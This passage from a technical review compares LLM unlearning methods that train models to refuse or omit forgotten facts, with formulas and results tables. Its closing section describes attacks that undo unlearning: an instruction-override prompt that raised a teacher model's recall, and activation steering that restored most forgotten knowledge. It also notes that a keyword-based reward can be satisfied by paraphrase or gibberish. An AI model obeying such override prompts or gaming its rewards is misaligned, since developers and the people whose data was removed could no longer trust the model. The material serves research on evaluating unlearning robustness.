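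AlphaEdit adjusts parameters in directions chosen to preserve other knowledge. The second method, WISE, stores its edits in a separate copy of some parameters. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, a Llama 2 model edited with AlphaEdit using the random refusals as targets answered "204 years ago." With tailored refusals as targets, it declined to answer, and its refusal named the book.

Twenty people rated the responses from 1 to 5. Tailored refusals raised the score for fit to the question by 0.39 for WISE and 0.23 for AlphaEdit. Trustworthiness rose by 0.13 for AlphaEdit but fell by 0.23 for WISE. The researchers call the fall an "alignment tax", though a simpler reading is that people trusted the plain "I don't have an answer to that" a little more. This comparison doesn't cover retained knowledge or general tasks, so it is evidence about the tone of the refusals but not about side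 effects elsewhere.

With random refusals, side effects depended heavily on the training method. Unlearning 40 general facts reduced Llama 2's word overlap on the facts it should keep from 0.82 to 0.76 with WISE, 0.69 with AlphaEdit and 0.45 with DPO. WISE did much worse on a Mistral model, where the overlap was only 0.13.

A shared refusal can be useful because it lets several forget questions be combined into one edit, which tailored refusals would rule out. ROME, an older editing method, severely damages the model when it has to make many edits. Li and colleagues joined the forget questions in groups of five and edited each group together, which reduced 80 edits to 16. ROME then scored 1.62 out of 2 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention, close to AlphaEdit's 1.64 and well above DPO's 1.12.

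### Redirecting activations

LUNAR, the method in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), changes what happens inside the model before it writes anything. Developers collect prompts that the model already declines, such as harmful requests or questions about things that don't exist. *TULIP* (2026) sets out the calculation, in which $a^{0}(x)$ is the original model's activation at one layer for prompt $x$. The redirection vector is the difference between two averages:

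$$r=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ref}}}\big[a^{0}(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\big[a^{0}(x)\big]$$

Training shifts the activations for forget questions by $c\,r$, where $c$ is a positive constant, and holds those for retain questions in place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LUNAR}=\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big\|a(x)-a^{0}(x)-c\,r\big\|_2+\mathbb{E}_{D_R}\big\|a(x)-a^{0}(x)\big\|_2$$

With $c=1$, the average activation for forget questions equals the average for declined prompts. Each question's activation still differs from that average by its own amount, so the model still has information about what the user asked and could mention it in the refusal. ReVa, by contrast, pulls every forget-set activation toward the same point.

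The choice of declined prompts affects what the refusal means. Harmful requests should produce something like "I can't help with that", whereas questions about an invented country should produce an admission of ignorance. Using the first kind of refusal for a private person who has asked for removal would wrongly suggest there is something dangerous about them.

### Rewarding any answer that leaves the facts out

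Reinforcement learning doesn't need a target text, only a way to score what the model writes. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) use it for unlearning in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* and call their method PURGE. They take the questions that the RWKU benchmark supplies for rejection tuning and discard the refusals. The model answers the questions, GPT-4 extracts from its answers the names and concepts that describe the person to be forgotten, and the researchers keep 50 terms. A response gets a reward of 1 if it contains none of these terms and 0 otherwise.

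For each question, the model writes a group of responses. The algorithm compares each reward $R_j$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)+\varepsilon}$$

If two of eight responses avoid the forbidden terms, those two get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get -0.58. Training makes the first two more likely and the others less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question. A KL penalty keeps the model near its earlier behaviour.

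The model may refuse, change the subject or make something up, as long as it avoids the terms. Gibberish would also earn the full reward, so the KL penalty has to keep the text readable. The table compares PURGE with rejection tuning on Phi-3 Mini, with results averaged over people who were unlearned one at a time.

| Model | Forget-set questions | Neighbour questions | General ability | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Fluency |
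|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.523 | 0.538 | 0.680 | 0.428 | 0.348 | 133.6 |
| Rejection tuning | 0.479 | 0.544 | 0.676 | 0.432 | 0.352 | 121.4 |
| PURGE | 0.422 | 0.525 | 0.644 | 0.418 | 0.327 | 140.9 |

Fluency fell with the fixed refusals and rose above the original model's level with PURGE. Zaradoukas and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of more natural text. RWKU's fluency score is based on the variety of word sequences, so it depends on length, as the repetitiveness score does.

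Rejection tuning did better than PURGE on neighbouring knowledge and on all three general measures. Most of the differences are smaller than the spread between people, but PURGE reduced general ability by 0.036, nine times as much as rejection tuning did. PURGE also removed more knowledge, although the model could still answer most of the questions it could answer before unlearning.

The researchers offer a theoretical limit on the damage. For any quality score $u$ between 0 and 1, the change in its average is at most:

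$$\Delta_u\leq\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}}$$

With the measured divergence of about 0.05, the bound allows a change of 0.16, and a drop that large in general ability would be a serious loss. The bound for retained knowledge also needs the divergence on retain questions, but the measured value comes from training on questions about the person to forget, so it provides little evidence about neighbours.

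### Refusals first, rewards afterwards

Reinforcement learning can make a behaviour more common only if the model sometimes shows it. A model that never refuses gives the algorithm no refusals to reward. *RULE* (2025) therefore starts with ordinary fine-tuning on refusals and uses rewards in a second stage to settle where refusing should stop. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay What Matters*, extend the method and give its reward for response $y$ to question $x$. Each part counts for half:

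$$R=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[y\text{ refuses}]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[k(x)\subset y], & x\in D_F\\[4pt]\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[y\text{ does not refuse}]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[\text{ROUGE-L}>\gamma], & x\in D_R\end{cases}$$

The term $k(x)$ appears to be a keyword from the question, so the best refusal mentions the question's subject. On retain questions, an unnecessary refusal scores 0, a wrong answer 0.5 and a correct answer 1. This scoring penalises over-refusal directly, as answer preservation does. GPT-4o mini writes the retain questions by swapping the person in a forget question for someone else, such as J.K. Rowling for Stephen King.

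Pang and colleagues noticed that the model soon masters the easy questions, after which the groups of responses to those questions contain no differences to learn from. Their version, ReRULE, stores groups with a low average reward and trains on them again later. The stored responses come from an earlier state of the model, so the algorithm reweights them by how likely the current model is to write them.

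The table shows results on famous people from RWKU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first and last columns give ROUGE scores, and the middle two give ratings of the responses to forget questions. All values are percentages.

| Model | Forget questions | Readability | Helpfulness | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 94.0 | 26.4 | 87.6 |
| Refusal fine-tuning only | 57.1 | 90.7 | 34.8 | 77.4 |
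| RULE | 27.7 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 73.7 |
| ReRULE | 24.2 | 95.2 | 56.3 | 74.1 |

The reward stage made refusals more readable and roughly halved what the model still revealed. The first stage had already lowered scores on neighbouring knowledge by 10 points, and the reward stage lowered them by another 3 to 4. Some of this loss may come from wrong answers, since the reward gives half marks for answering wrongly instead of refusing, but ROUGE doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals.

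On TOFU with 2 authors to forget, utility was 0.632 for both IDK fine-tuning and DPO, 0.615 for RULE and 0.608 for ReRULE, compared with 0.624 for the original model. The fixed refusals did no measurable harm on this easy task, so there was no lost utility for rewards to restore. Rewards did make forgetting more thorough, with a ROUGE of 0.13 on the forget set compared with 0.18 for IDK fine-tuning.

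Replay helped most with the Harry Potter books, where it raised the retain score from 46.3 to 56.2, about the original model's level. Storing random groups instead left the score at 46.3, which is good evidence that the gain comes from the difficult questions. However, the helpfulness of refusals fell from 38.2 to 28.7, and that experiment had no fixed-refusal baseline.

### Misleading answers, extra cost and hidden knowledge

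Invented alternatives give up the main advantage of a refusal, which is that it states nothing false. AltPO's score for sensible responses counts a believable falsehood as a success. Mekala and colleagues suggest training on several alternatives so that the model has low confidence in each, then filtering out low-confidence answers when it responds. Every product that uses the model would then need a working filter. ReLearn's vague answers are safer, but they can still imply something false, for example that a person has a public email address.

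Most of these methods also need more preparation or computation than a list of refusals. For one dataset, ReLearn used about 1.15 million input tokens and 310,000 output tokens from a large DeepSeek model, and data generation and training took four hours. ReRULE took two hours on four graphics processors for TOFU's 80 training examples, and 22 hours for RWKU. Reasoned refusals also need a second model to write the traces. *RULE* depends on synthetic questions for the boundary between refusing and answering, which the paper lists as a possible obstacle to wider use. DUET is the exception, with about 2,200 tokens of training questions, though its developers had Claude refine the instructions over several rounds.

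A model that gives better refusals may also still have the knowledge it was meant to forget. PURGE checks for particular words, so a response can state the fact in other words and still earn the reward. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the knowledge is gone or just harder to reach. DUET's student model held up better than its teacher when a prompt told it to ignore earlier instructions. The student's Harry Potter score rose from 6.0 to 7.3, while the teacher's rose from 4.5 to 37.6. But that attack targets the teacher's instruction, which the student never had.

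*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* reports a more thorough test of models trained with DPO toward varied refusals. The researchers compared activations before and after unlearning and found that the early layers had hardly changed. They computed a single direction from the difference. Shifting the activations along it while the model ran restored about 50% of the forgotten knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model, with no further training. LUNAR deliberately trains a model to add one such direction, so someone with access to the parameters might be able to subtract it.
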